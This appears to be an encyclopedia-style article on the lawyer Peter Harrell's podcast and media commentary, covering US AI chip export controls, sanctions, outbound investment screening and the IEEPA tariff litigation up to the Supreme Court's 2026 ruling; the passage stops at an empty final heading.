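# Peter Harrell's podcast and media appearances on AI chips and economic security

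## Who Peter Harrell is and what the chip controls do

Peter Harrell is an American lawyer who worked on international economics in the Biden White House in 2021 and 2022. Since leaving, he has regularly talked on podcasts and to reporters about the export controls, sanctions, tariffs and investment limits that the United States uses against its rivals. He has been a frequent guest on ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, and on the podcasts of Lawfare, a publication on national security law. Much of his discussion there is about the American effort to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China.

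### From sanctions to the White House

Harrell worked on sanctions before he worked on chips. He was at the State Department from 2009 to 2014, according to *Peter Harrell*, a profile by the Carnegie Endowment, the Washington think tank where he was a nonresident scholar. He spent the first three years on the Policy Planning Staff, which advises the secretary of state, and the last two as deputy assistant secretary for counter threat finance and sanctions. In that second job, according to a biography at the Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' group, he helped develop the sanctions against Iran, Russia and Syria and ease those on Myanmar. From 2015 he advised companies on sanctions compliance as a private attorney, and in September 2020 he joined Joe Biden's transition team.

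In January 2021 Harrell became senior director for international economics, a joint post at the National Security Council and the National Economic Council. He co-led Biden's programme to make American supply chains more resilient, led negotiations with the European Union over data privacy, and represented the White House on the committee that reviews foreign investment in American companies. After Russia invaded Ukraine, he worked on the sanctions and export controls against Russia.

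Harrell left the White House in November 2022. The Miller Center's presidential staff entry, *Peter Harrell*, gives the month but says its researchers could not establish the day. The date fits Bloomberg News' *Biden National Security Aide Plans Departure, Adding to Reshuffle* (2022), which reported on 7 September that he would leave within two months. The first controls on AI chips for China came out in October 2022, the month before he left. How much he had to do with them is less clear. ChinaTalk lists export controls and investment restrictions among the things he worked on in the White House, but the Carnegie profile names only the controls on Russia.

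In February 2023 he testified before the House Financial Services Committee. Carnegie has since ended his affiliation, probably recently, since it was still publishing him on 29 June 2026. In *The Future of American Economic Power*, published that day, Harrell (2026) tied that future to Trump's ambitions, the backlash against them abroad, and forces outside government control such as advances in AI. *Peter Harrell*, his speaker page at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, lists him as a visiting scholar at Georgetown's Institute of International Economic Law and as a practising attorney. He advises companies and investors on sanctions and trade compliance, so he has clients with an interest in the rules he comments on. Lawfare lists him as a contributor.

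### Where he has spoken

Harrell appears both as a guest and as an interviewer. In 2024 he was a guest on *ChinaTalk* with Nazak Nikakhtar, who had led the Commerce Department's export control bureau under Trump. That June, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank where he had once been an adjunct fellow, put him on a panel and released the recording on its economic security podcast, *Derisky Business*. He returned to the podcast in October 2025 for the episode *What's an Economic Security Agreement and Why Does the U.S. Need Them?*

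Harrell appeared on two Lawfare podcasts, first *Rational Security*, a weekly news roundtable (Anderson, Frazier and colleagues, 2025), and then *Scaling Laws*, which covers AI law and policy (Rozenshtein, Egan and colleagues, 2025). In January 2026 he recorded a long conversation for *Statecraft*, an interview podcast about how government works. He told the host "I'm a lawyer" and deferred to a fellow guest, the economist Daleep Singh, on the inflation figures.

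Harrell's own podcast, *Security Economics*, dates from at least February 2025. He released nine episodes between then and late August, four of them with Brad Setser, a trade economist at the Council on Foreign Relations. In 2026 the podcast covered critical minerals in March and a year of tariffs in April. By November, Lawfare was carrying the series on its daily feed, *Lawfare Daily*, where Harrell talked with Aya Ibrahim (2026), a former Biden official now at the AI Now Institute.

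| Date | Outlet | Other speakers | Subject | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June 2024 | CNAS, *Derisky Business* | Authors of a CNAS report | US economic strategy towards China | None found |
| 2024, before the election | ChinaTalk | Nazak Nikakhtar | Competition policy for the next president | Yes |
| 29 January 2025 | Anderson and colleagues, *Rational Security* | Scott Anderson, Kevin Frazier, Eugenia Lostri | The week's news, including a dispute with Colombia | None found |
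| 2 February 2025 | Security Economics | Brad Setser | Trump's new tariffs | None found |
| 8 March 2025 | Security Economics | Jason Furman | Tariffs, industrial policy, AI regulation, export controls | None found |
| 19 August 2025 | Rozenshtein and colleagues, *Scaling Laws* | Alan Rozenshtein, Janet Egan, Sam Winter-Levy | AI chip sales to China for a 15% revenue share | Yes, machine-made |
| 24 August 2025 | Security Economics | Itai Grinberg | Tax and national security | None found |
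| 29 October 2025 | CNAS, *Derisky Business* | Emily Kilcrease, Geoffrey Gertz | Putting export controls into trade deals | None found |
| 14 January 2026 (recorded) | Statecraft | Daleep Singh, Arnab Datta | One year of Trump's economic policy abroad | Yes |
| 3 April 2026 | Harrell, *Security Economics* | Brad Setser, Greta Peisch | A year of tariffs | None found |
| 13 November 2026 | Ibrahim, *Lawfare Daily* | Aya Ibrahim | The next Congress, AI regulation, China | None found |
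| 17 November 2026 | ITIF conference | Not listed | The economic contest with China | None found |

The table makes the written record look more complete than it is. Several episodes are available only as audio with a short description, which gives the topic and guests but not what Harrell argued. Lawfare's *Podcasts* page offers transcripts for select episodes only, and some transcripts are machine-made. The *Scaling Laws* transcript carries a warning about errors, and it misspells the Chinese AI company DeepSeek as "Deep Seq" and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as "Jensen Wong". The exact wording in such transcripts may be wrong, though the general argument is usually clear. ChinaTalk and Statecraft publish much cleaner text.

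### How a chip export control works

An export control forbids sending listed goods or technology abroad, or requires a government licence to do so. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules for chips and decides whether to grant licences. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence.

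The chip rules start from a threshold that BIS sets on a chosen measure of chip performance. A company must apply for a licence to send a chip above the threshold to China, but can generally sell chips below it without one. Chipmakers with large Chinese sales therefore have an obvious reason to design chips just below the threshold. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, said that the government draws a line and new chips appear just underneath it. He called this "the typical game" in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, an August 2025 episode without Harrell.

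Nvidia's H20 is the most important example here. For the purpose of the controls, the two main measures of an AI chip are its calculations per second and its memory bandwidth, which is how fast it moves data in and out of memory. The rules limited calculations per second but not memory bandwidth. So Nvidia built a chip with roughly a seventh of the computing power of its H100, then a leading chip, and gave it six units of the fastest memory available, where the H100 has five. According to Heim's figures, the H20 moves four terabytes a second. Huawei's best comparable chip, the Ascend 910C, moves 3.2.

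Whether that obeys the controls or defeats them depends on what one wants them to prevent. Training a large AI model, when it learns from data, takes mostly raw calculation, and Heim agreed that the H20 is poor at it. Running a finished model depends much more on memory. When BIS revised the rules in 2023, running models may have seemed less important than training them. Reasoning models, which came later, work through a problem at length before answering and so do far more of their computing after training. Janet Egan of CNAS told Rozenshtein and colleagues that memory-rich chips help with this, and that models running on them can also produce synthetic data and test designs for the next round of training. If she is right, controls that cover only training chips will not hold back training for long.

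A threshold also doesn't limit quantity, because it applies to each chip separately. Heim thought quantity mattered more than quality, since a few thousand H20s would be very different from a million. Another gap is geographic. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was building large computing clusters in Malaysia, where Heim said it could buy whatever chips it liked. The American government was still working on this problem in late 2026. PBS News' *U.S. works to close loophole that let China access advanced AI chips* (2026) reported on 16 November that the Trump administration had announced new restrictions on overseas data centres that day, partly to counter smuggling.

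How strict the licence requirement is depends on how officials decide the applications. BIS can impose a requirement quickly, without writing a new rule, by sending a company an "is-informed" letter saying that a particular product now needs a licence. Nvidia received such a letter about the H20 in April 2025, and people took it as a ban because the government was clearly going to refuse the applications. Three months later, without changing the requirement, the government said it would grant the licences.

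### The rules from October 2022 to January 2025

Controls on the Chinese semiconductor industry began in Trump's first term and grew under Biden. The October 2022 rules extended the controls to advanced AI chips, the best of which on sale at the time was Nvidia's A100, and also restricted the machines that make chips. A ban on finished chips achieves little if China can buy the equipment to make its own. Much of that equipment comes from the Netherlands and Japan, so the United States could not control it alone. Egan, who used to work for the Australian government, stressed that Washington had asked those allies to accept real losses for their companies.

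Nvidia responded to the controls by making weaker versions of its chips for Chinese customers. The revised rules of October 2023 restricted the first of these, the A800 and H800. Nvidia followed them with the H20 at the start of 2024 and sold it to China throughout that year. Biden administration officials argued fiercely about whether to stop the sales. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at Carnegie, told Rozenshtein and colleagues that the administration would probably have banned the chip with another year in office, and Heim likewise blamed the delay on competing interests and a lack of time. Harrell had left government more than a year before the H20 went on sale, so he had no official part in that argument.

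In December 2024 the administration barred sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the component that makes the H20 good at running models. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, then produced it at the leading edge. Chinese chipmakers could no longer import the memory for their own processors, but Nvidia could still sell them the same kind of memory already mounted on an H20. In January 2025 the administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which limited chip purchases by a wide range of other countries because it feared they would pass the chips on. The Trump administration later rolled the rule back.

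### What the controls were meant to achieve

Winter-Levy said the Biden administration was trying to balance two aims. It wanted to deny Chinese AI companies the best chips, because it expected advanced AI to matter for national security. It also wanted those companies to keep buying weaker American chips, so that they would have less reason to switch to Chinese suppliers and fund their improvement. On this view, the H20 was at first roughly what the policy called for rather than a loophole, because it was not the best chip but Chinese firms would still choose it over Huawei's. The dispute was over how good a chip to allow.

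There is decent evidence that denying China advanced chips worked, at least up to 2025. Winter-Levy cited a US government estimate that Huawei could make about 200,000 AI chips a year. Heim compared that with about ten million on the American side, a gap of fifty to one before accounting for quality. Winter-Levy added that nearly every Chinese AI company had said publicly that its main obstacle was getting enough advanced chips. DeepSeek's R1 model complicates this evidence, and it alarmed Washington in early 2025 because it was so good despite the controls. Egan said DeepSeek had trained on Nvidia chips that reached China before the controls took full effect, or through smugglers. She offered this as the general understanding, not as a documented fact. If she is right, R1 is better evidence of late and leaky enforcement than of a flaw in the idea of denying chips.

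The other half of the aim is much harder to judge. Allowing chip sales helps the companies Washington wants to hold back, but blocking them gives those companies more reason to buy from Huawei. Supporters of sales argue that American chips take customers away from Chinese manufacturers and keep Chinese programmers on Nvidia's software. Critics reply that Beijing already spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on its domestic industry and won't cut that spending because Nvidia sells a few more processors.

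Heim's account of the buyers suggests that the critics have the stronger argument. He said the big Chinese cloud companies want Nvidia's chips but buy Huawei's anyway, because they cannot tell when the next American decision will cut them off. Selling them H20s does not remove that fear. But American policy created it, and Heim, who wanted the H20 banned, accepted that the controls had pushed Huawei toward making its own chips and that this could not be reversed.

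## 2023 and 2024: how to make controls, sanctions and industrial policy work together

In 2023 and 2024 Harrell talked more about the government that had to control chips than about particular chips. On 13 November 2023 he appeared on a 57-minute episode of ChinaTalk, *Peter Harrell on Bureaucratic Barriers to Competition*. The episode has no transcript, but its short description lists three subjects: why the executive branch does or doesn't act, which reforms might speed up its decisions, and lessons about China from the sanctions on Russia. He had written about the Russian sanctions that March.

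### Lessons from the sanctions on Russia

Harrell (2023), in *The Limits of Economic Warfare*, an essay for Foreign Affairs, argued that sanctions can badly damage a country without changing its leaders' decisions. He had worked on the Russian sanctions. The Biden administration threatened Moscow with sanctions in late 2021 to prevent an invasion, but Putin invaded anyway. Russia's economy then shrank by a little over 2% in 2022, while some early estimates had predicted a fall of 10% or more. High energy prices had raised Russia's oil revenue by about a fifth, Moscow had spent years preparing, and the West had left dozens of Russian banks connected to the international financial system. Harrell doubted that greater economic damage would have changed Putin's decisions. Syria's economy had halved in a decade and Venezuela's had shrunk by three quarters in six years, yet both regimes were still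 in power when he wrote.

In May 2024 he applied this to China in *Testimony of Peter E. Harrell*, written evidence to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Harrell (2024) doubted that the threat of sanctions would stop Xi Jinping from attacking Taiwan if Xi thought the objective essential, because Xi might accept sanctions as a consequence. Harrell thought the fear of losing the war would be the real deterrent. On this view, export controls matter mostly because they slow China's military development before any war.

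Russia offers modest evidence of that effect. Harrell cited the Kyiv School of Economics, which found that by late 2023 Russia's imports of battlefield goods were about 10% below their pre-war level, and its imports of critical components about 29% below. Russia had found new suppliers, many of them in China. The Russian case is also an imperfect guide to how controls would affect China, because China makes much of what Russia has to import. To address this, Harrell proposed controlling products that China cannot readily get at home, as the chip rules do.

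He was more worried about the future of financial sanctions. In *Has the US reached “peak sanctions”?*, a Brookings Institution paper, Harrell (2024) described how Russia and China were building payment channels beyond American reach. The share of China's foreign trade priced in its own currency had risen from about 20% in 2020 to about 35%. He wanted Washington to make more use of secondary sanctions, which threaten a company in a third country for dealing with someone the United States has already sanctioned. If a penalty applies only to deals that use American banks, an Indian refiner has a reason to stop using them, whereas a secondary sanction threatens the refiner however it pays.

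In his testimony, Harrell extended the idea to chips by suggesting sanctions on foreign companies that sell China high-end chips or chipmaking machines from countries outside the American-led controls. He admitted that other governments resent such threats. He also thought it diplomatically impossible to sanction China's own payment platforms, which makes the tool weakest against China, the country that worried him most.

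### The chip controls as a model

Harrell told the commission that the chip controls had "the hallmarks of a successful export control strategy". They had a clear purpose and, since October 2022, had covered China as a whole. China had got around the earlier rules, which named individual companies, by using front companies and transfers between firms. He saw the repeated revisions as a strength, because officials could start with narrow controls, then find and close the gaps.

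*Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a less flattering account of the same history, describing a pattern of underestimating how well China could work around technical thresholds. The rules were meant to keep Chinese chipmaking at the 14- or 16-nanometre level (smaller numbers mean more advanced chips). But in September 2023 Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone turned out to contain a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. SMIC could not buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so it used older ones and printed the finest patterns in several passes.

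Revising a control works only if the change comes before China has adapted, and another of Harrell's own lessons suggests that it often won't. Huawei stockpiled Western chips before the 2020 controls took effect, and in 2023 Chinese chipmakers rushed to buy Dutch and Japanese machines before those governments' rules began. Harrell therefore wanted as little time as possible between announcing a control and enforcing it. But buyers get much the same warning if a government is known for starting with narrow controls and widening them later.

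He wanted to repeat the approach in other fields. He proposed starting with the White House list of critical technologies, which had 18 entries, and adding older military industries such as aerospace. He also said he generally agreed with Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, who wanted a "high fence" around a "small yard" of technologies. Harrell's list would make the yard fairly large, even if officials controlled only a few products in each field. He asked for more money for BIS to enforce the controls, a team of economists there to estimate their costs, and tracking tags with "kill switches" on sensitive equipment. Yet he ranked export controls below investment at home, because they cannot stop China from having a technology that it invents first.

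### What the president should decide

The second ChinaTalk episode, with Nazak Nikakhtar, dates from July 2024, before Joe Biden withdrew from the election. The host, Jordan Schneider, raised licensing figures that BIS had released that month.

Nikakhtar complained that presidents give their departments slogans such as "deterrence" and "technological superiority" and leave them to work out the rest. She wanted the White House to name the sectors and the legal tools. Harrell partly agreed. He told ChinaTalk that the president should set the direction and go "one or two levels below that", for example by deciding whether investment screening covers only technology or supply chains too. But he thought the president shouldn't be asked to decide on a list of 600 Chinese companies one by one. He made exceptions for sanctions on China's largest companies and for blocking foreign takeovers, which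 by law only the president can do.

ChinaTalk tidied the conversation for print. A report in the trade newsletter Export Compliance Daily, *Former Biden, Trump Officials Say More Actions Expected to Constrain China Tech* (2024), quotes Harrell more bluntly: "You can't micromanage from the very, very top". He argued that mid-level officials carry out the policy, so their superiors in the departments have to believe in it, and that the people who write a strategy should stay on to execute it.

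Schneider doubted that any White House could provide such clarity. Cabinet members are ambitious and disagree, and he guessed that foreign policy takes about a fifth of a president's time, with only part of that going to Asia. Harrell didn't mind disagreement as long as the president settled it and everyone then followed the decision, but that still requires the president to find the time.

His best example of departments working together was port cranes. China dominates the market, and its cranes can track cargo and send the data to China. The Coast Guard made it harder for American ports to buy them, and the administration used infrastructure money to encourage a Japanese manufacturer to build cranes in the United States. Without that funding, the ports would have had few other places to buy cranes.

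He made a similar argument about subsidies. If the government pays for a minerals plant or a factory for older kinds of chips, and subsidised Chinese goods then flood the market, the plant will close and the money will be lost. In the 1980s the Reagan administration supported American chipmakers through SEMATECH, an industry research consortium, and also pressed Japan to stop selling chips below cost. Nikakhtar complained that Biden's supply-chain programme offered companies money but no protection from Chinese prices. Harrell, who had co-led that programme, said that "tariffs or some other barriers" would be necessary.

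Harrell reported good progress on semiconductors and batteries, mixed progress on critical minerals, and the least progress on pharmaceuticals, though he was assessing his own work. On minerals, he blamed the difficulty of getting permission to open a mine, which tariffs can't fix.

### How far to separate from China, and at what cost

Nikakhtar wanted to go much further than Harrell. She thought market economies should trade mainly with one another, because the Chinese state distorts any market it enters. When she was at the Commerce Department, officials estimated the effect of ending all trade, investment and technology transfer with China. They put the short-run loss at 3 to 5% of American GDP and expected "enormous gains" later, assuming companies found other suppliers.

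Schneider thought 5% looked low given inflation, and asked who else would make something like Apple's Vision Pro headset. Nikakhtar replied that in 2005 Americans could get everything they needed. Schneider answered that he "would not want to go back to living in 2005", according to Export Compliance Daily. Much of Nikakhtar's estimate depends on the assumption about substitutes that Schneider was questioning.

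Harrell did not defend the estimate. He said that the disaster people had predicted from Trump's first-term tariffs had not come, and that companies can move away from China without much disruption if they have time. This is decent evidence for gradual change in selected industries, but little evidence about a complete break, which he had told Congress in January 2024 he did not want.

He also argued that many of the sales American companies lose in China will move to other markets. According to industry figures in his testimony, about 29% of the world's semiconductors are sold in China, but many go into products that Chinese factories assemble for export. If the assembly moves to another country, the chip sales move with it. This argument is good for phone chips but much weaker for AI chips like the H20, because Chinese cloud companies install those in their own data centres and can turn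 to Huawei instead.

Harrell treated tariffs on China differently from tariffs on other countries. He supported Biden's 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars, which he credited with preventing the flood of cheap imports that Europe had seen. He was "deeply skeptical" of Trump's proposal for a 10% tariff on imports from all countries, which he said would raise the price of Mexican avocados and of Ozempic, made mostly in Europe, for little strategic benefit. He also wanted to work with allies to build markets large enough to compete with China. As an example, he cited an agreement with Canada and Finland to build icebreakers. Sanctions had helped bring about the agreement by forcing the Russian owners out of a Finnish shipyard, where Canadian investors replaced them.

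Allies were also the reason he worried about loopholes. Schneider said BIS had approved about $350 billion in sales to Huawei over five years, despite Huawei's place on the Entity List. In the newsletter, the figure is about $335 billion and covers all the Chinese organisations on the list. Nikakhtar said officials began reviewing applications to sell to Huawei case by case about 18 months after listing the company, and that such reviews nearly always end in approval. Meanwhile, Washington was asking the Netherlands and Japan to give up sales of chipmaking machines. She said the Dutch were asking whether all the big American rules were so easy to get around.

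Harrell agreed that allies notice when tough rules come with "lots and lots of loopholes", and that this makes it harder to ask them for costly controls. But he said in May that the United States had been broadly successful in getting the Dutch and Japanese to cooperate, though they still let their citizens service machines already in China. He also thought the United States sometimes has to act first because allied governments may be unwilling to move before it does.

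### American money in Chinese technology companies

Export controls do not cover investment, so in August 2023 Biden signed an executive order to restrict American investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum computing and AI. Such rules, known as outbound investment screening, either forbid an investment or require the investor to report it. Harrell explained their purpose on 17 January 2024 at a House Committee on Foreign Affairs hearing, *Examining the Flow of U.S. Money Into China's Military Might*. An American company may not ship an advanced chipmaking tool to China, he said, but an American venture capitalist could put $20 million into a Chinese start-up trying to build the same tool, then help it hire people and make contacts.

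Harrell wanted the rules to cover whole sectors, because the government learns too late which companies are dangerous. Americans had invested in SenseTime, a Chinese surveillance company, as early as 2017, but the government did not understand its role in Xinjiang until 2019.

Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, objected that China earns about a third of a trillion dollars a year from its trade surplus with the United States, so a Chinese start-up that is a good investment will find $20 million at home. He thought the know-how that comes with the money was a better target. Nikkei Asia's *China AI startups draw early funding from U.S. investors*, which reported a Georgetown University study, gives some support for this. More than 90% of American investment in Chinese AI companies had come at the venture capital stage, and the investors brought contacts and a well-known name.

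Sherman's objection applies most strongly to the position Harrell took on ChinaTalk that summer. The Treasury was considering whether to exempt passive investors, who put money into a foreign fund but don't help run the companies it buys. Harrell wanted the rules to cover all such private investments above $1 million, including those in AI companies. Passive investors supply little except capital, which is what China can most easily replace. Harrell answered that no other rule covered these investments and that American dollars should not pay for Chinese AI.

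Harrell would have left publicly traded shares out of the new rules, since the government could already forbid Americans to buy them by putting a company on a list of firms linked to the Chinese military. Matthew Pottinger, Trump's former deputy national security adviser, testified beside him and wanted the rules to cover publicly traded companies too. Pottinger said the government had put only 68 names on the list, and Harrell also wanted officials to use it more. But the list names individual companies, the method Harrell had just criticised, though a publicly traded company is harder to hide than a start-up.

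An article in Time argued, by contrast, that the United States would do better to use the global influence of its venture capital than to join a race to restrict investment. Harrell had told the committee that Washington had tried since the 1990s to change China through economic engagement, and that this did not work under Xi. He said that the Chinese state tells companies in strategic industries what to do, whoever their investors are.

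### "Creative lawyering" and TikTok

Schneider told his guests about a civil servant who never asked government lawyers to help write a new rule, because they only said what was forbidden. Harrell replied that "creative lawyering is crucial". He wanted lawyers who look for a solution within existing laws, including the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 law behind most American sanctions, but who have the integrity to refuse when a proposal is truly illegal. In his Brookings paper he had praised an example of this, the Trump administration's rule against selling chips to Huawei if they were designed or made with American technology, even in a foreign factory.

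Nikakhtar wants officials to worry less about being sued and to ask how likely they are to win. Harrell's standard is stricter, but it leaves much to the lawyer's judgment, because he gave no test for when a creative reading of the law becomes unlawful. That question became much more pressing when Trump used IEEPA for tariffs in 2025.

Harrell added that on China, officials can often get a new law from Congress instead of stretching an old one. His example was the April 2024 act that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or have it removed from American app stores. He had supported the act in his testimony as a way to stop China from collecting Americans' data and covertly influencing opinion. The Supreme Court upheld it unanimously on 17 January 2025, and it took effect two days later. Trump then ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days (McAllister and Jin, 2025, *President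 Trump's Executive Order Halts TikTok Ban*).

### His forecast for the next administration

At the end of the ChinaTalk episode, Harrell said he was optimistic. In his view, American policy on China had undergone "a total transformation" since he joined the State Department in 2009, and the change had continued under presidents of both parties. He expected further steps to secure supply chains, keep the technological lead over China and build coalitions abroad, whoever won in November.

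The part about technology did poorly in the first year. The retreat from Biden's AI diffusion rule, which the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) expected that May, is weak evidence of this, because the rule was mainly about countries other than China. Better evidence comes from The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), in which a former official from both the first Trump and the Biden administrations said that "export controls aren't in vogue". By then Nvidia's chief executive was making deals directly with the president. Sullivan, who served under Biden and is not a neutral judge of Trump, went further in The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), saying that the wider technology competition did not register in Trump's thinking about China.

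Harrell had expected a trend from two administrations to continue under a third, although he had said in the same conversation that the president sets the direction. His forecast looked somewhat better by November 2026, when the administration announced its restrictions on overseas data centres.

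## From February 2025: tariffs and the limits of emergency powers

In February 2025 Trump became the first president to impose tariffs under IEEPA, the emergency law behind most American sanctions. Harrell spent the next year arguing on podcasts and in court that the law did not allow this. He was one of several lawyers who filed friend-of-the-court briefs, which let people outside a lawsuit put arguments to the judges, on behalf of members of Congress. The lawyers represented 148 members in the trade court, 191 on appeal, and 207 by the time of Carnegie Endowment's *Trump’s $200 Billion Tariff Showdown at the Supreme Court* (2025), a podcast episode published on the day of the Supreme Court hearing.

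Harrell was therefore an advocate as well as an analyst, but he had published his view before Trump signed the first tariff order, so he did not adopt it for a client. He mentioned the brief on Lawfare's podcast in June. ChinaTalk's *Tariffs on Trial*, a November episode with Oren Cass, the chief economist of the think tank American Compass, does not mention the brief when introducing him, though the show notes link to it. Jennifer Hillman, a Georgetown law professor, said on Lawfare in April that she agreed with him completely. According to CFR, she also worked on the trade court brief, so her agreement adds little independent support.

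### What the law lets a president do

To use IEEPA, a president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. The president may then act to "deal with" it. The law lists nine verbs for the actions allowed, including "regulate" and "prohibit", and applies them to imports, exports and other dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. Carter first used it for sanctions on Iran in 1979, and Biden used it to ban Russian oil in 2022.

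IEEPA matters for technology too. In *Trump's Tariffs and the Law* (Anderson, Claussen and colleagues, 2025), a discussion of the first tariffs on 27 February, Harrell said that IEEPA had supported the whole export control system for about 20 years, after Congress let the export control statute lapse. The chip controls now rest on ECRA, so a ruling on IEEPA would not directly affect them. But Biden had also used IEEPA "somewhat creatively", as Harrell put it, to restrict Chinese internet-connected cars and transfers of bulk data to China. Those rules could be at risk if the courts narrow IEEPA too far.

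Trump's first orders put tariffs of 25% on most Canadian and Mexican goods and 10% on most Chinese goods because of drug trafficking. In April he added tariffs of at least 10% on imports from every country, with higher rates for dozens of them, and cited the trade deficit as the emergency. The April tariff on Chinese goods rose from 34% to 84% and then to 125% within about a week, as Chief Justice John Roberts later recounted in the Supreme Court case *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026).

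Trump could not have moved that fast under the ordinary tariff laws. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 requires an investigation into a country's unfair practices and a period for public comment. Section 232 of a 1962 law requires the Commerce Department to investigate a threat to national security. IEEPA requires only a declaration. Harrell said in April that Trump wanted to remake the world economy "at the stroke of a Sharpie". In February, he had suggested that Trump might prefer tariffs to sanctions because the United States at least collects money if the other country refuses to give in.

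### Does "regulate" include "tax"?

The government argued that a power to "regulate" imports includes a power to tax them. Its best precedent came from 1971, when Richard Nixon took the dollar off gold and imposed a tariff of up to 10% for four months. A Japanese zipper maker, Yoshida, sued for a refund. The Nixon administration defended the tariff under the Trading with the Enemy Act, IEEPA's predecessor, which used nearly the same words, and an appeals court accepted that defense in 1975. Two years later Congress put those words into IEEPA.

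Harrell gave his answer on 8 April in *Trump’s New Global Tariffs and the Court Fights to Come* (Anderson, Harrell and colleagues, 2025), a discussion of the worldwide tariffs. The Constitution gives the tariff power to Congress. IEEPA never mentions tariffs, and presidents had used it more than 60 times without imposing one. The Yoshida court had approved only a small, temporary tariff and warned that an unlimited one might be different. Harrell also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which Congress must speak clearly before a president can use a statute to make a very large policy change. The Supreme Court had used the doctrine in 2022 to rule that an old clean air law did not let the government force a nationwide move away from coal, and Harrell thought the tariff case was much like that one.

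Hillman added that Congress had dealt with Nixon's problem in another statute. Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows tariffs of up to 15% for 150 days when the country has a serious balance-of-payments problem. This is a good argument, but the order of events weakens it. The appeals court upheld Nixon's tariff after Congress had passed section 122, and Congress still reused the same wording in 1977.

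Opponents could also argue that there was no real emergency, or that the tariffs did not address the one declared. Harrell expected them to dispute the emergency because the United States had run a trade deficit for about 50 years. The main plaintiffs hardly raised that argument, and by June he said he would have advised them not to, because appeals courts had held that judges cannot review emergency declarations.

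Whether the tariffs dealt with the emergency was an awkward question for Harrell, a sanctions lawyer. Hillman asked what a tariff on a T-shirt had to do with fentanyl. Harrell pointed out that the United States also bans new investment in Russian T-shirt factories, which have little to do with the war in Ukraine. Presidents use such measures as leverage, and he expected the administration to defend the tariffs the same way. He preferred to argue that the emergency powers statute does not mention tariffs.

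### The two rulings of May 2025

Two courts ruled against the tariffs within a day of each other. Anderson and Harrell (2025) compared the decisions on 3 June in *Two Courts Rule Against Trump’s IEEPA Tariffs, with Peter Harrell*.

Judge Rudolph Contreras, of the federal district court in Washington, found that IEEPA allows no tariffs. His order protected only the two educational toy companies that had sued. The Court of International Trade, a specialist court, blocked the tariffs nationwide but left open the possibility that IEEPA allows some. It held that a president who wants tariffs to fix a trade deficit must use section 122 and accept its limits. It rejected the drug tariffs because taxing ordinary Canadian, Mexican and Chinese goods does not "deal with" drug trafficking. It also thought that the Constitution's nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from handing over an unlimited tariff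 power.

Harrell saw "almost no impact" on sanctions if Contreras's reading prevailed, because sanctions don't depend on tariffs. The trade court's reasoning worried him more. If a specific statute displaces IEEPA, people under terrorism or drug sanctions could argue that Congress has separate laws for those too. If every measure must act directly on the declared threat, the government would find it harder to sanction parts of the Russian economy only to gain leverage.

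He was already thinking of ways round this. Through what he called "creative drafting", an official could define the threat broadly enough to cover the leverage. Governments had done something similar when European courts demanded proof linking sanctioned people to bad acts. They began to sanction people and companies for their position or industry instead, such as being a Russian official or working in Iran's energy sector.

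Harrell predicted that the appeals court would uphold the trade court's result, and it did. But four of its judges dissented and would have upheld the tariffs.

### At the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court heard the case on 5 November 2025. Cass told ChinaTalk that the justices would probably set out some principles and send the case back to a lower court. Harrell thought they were more likely than not to reject at least the worldwide tariffs. Harrell's prediction was closer, though the Court went further than he had predicted.

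He also told ChinaTalk that he thought the government's strongest intuitive argument was that if IEEPA lets a president ban all trade with a country, it should also let him take the milder step of taxing that trade. Marty Lederman, another Georgetown law professor, gave a harder version in *Supreme Court Oral Arguments on President Trump’s Tariffs* (Anderson, Claussen and colleagues, 2025), a discussion of the hearing. He asked whether Congress would really have wanted to stop a president from using a tariff to press a foreign country to release American hostages. Harrell thought the hearing might have gone quite differently if the only tariffs at issue had been those on India for buying Russian oil, since presidents have long used IEEPA sanctions for that purpose.

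On 20 February 2026 the Court ruled six to three that IEEPA authorises no tariffs. Roberts wrote that the government could not name any other statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, can regulate share trading but cannot tax it. IEEPA also covers exports, and the Constitution's Export Clause forbids taxes on exports, so the government's reading would make part of the law unconstitutional. Yoshida, a single narrow ruling by a specialist appeals court, had not settled what the words meant.

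The Court answered the embargo argument by saying that tariffs are a different kind of power because they raise money from American importers. The result still looks odd from abroad, since a president may ban all Indian products but not impose a 10% tariff on them. The reason is that a tariff, unlike an embargo, gives a president revenue that Congress has not voted for. Harrell's guess about why Trump liked tariffs supports the Court's distinction.

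Only Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine. The three liberal justices thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Harrell had told Lawfare in June that the constitutional questions would be among the most important, but the Court did not need the nondelegation doctrine to decide the case.

Brett Kavanaugh wrote the main dissent, which Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito joined. He argued that Congress often means to give presidents wide discretion in foreign affairs, so the major questions doctrine should not apply there. Roberts agreed that presidents have some foreign affairs powers of their own, but replied that taxing imports in peacetime is not one of them. In Schneider's *SCOTUS Slashes Tariffs!*, recorded on the day of the decision, Harrell said the dissenters needed "convoluted reasons" to apply the doctrine to environmental rules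 but not to tariffs. That seems too harsh, because the distinction between domestic and foreign policy is old. Harrell had also called the legal arguments "fairly straightforward" on Carnegie's podcast. But three justices and four appeals judges dissented, so Cass was nearer the truth in saying that many of the questions were very close.

### What the decision left standing

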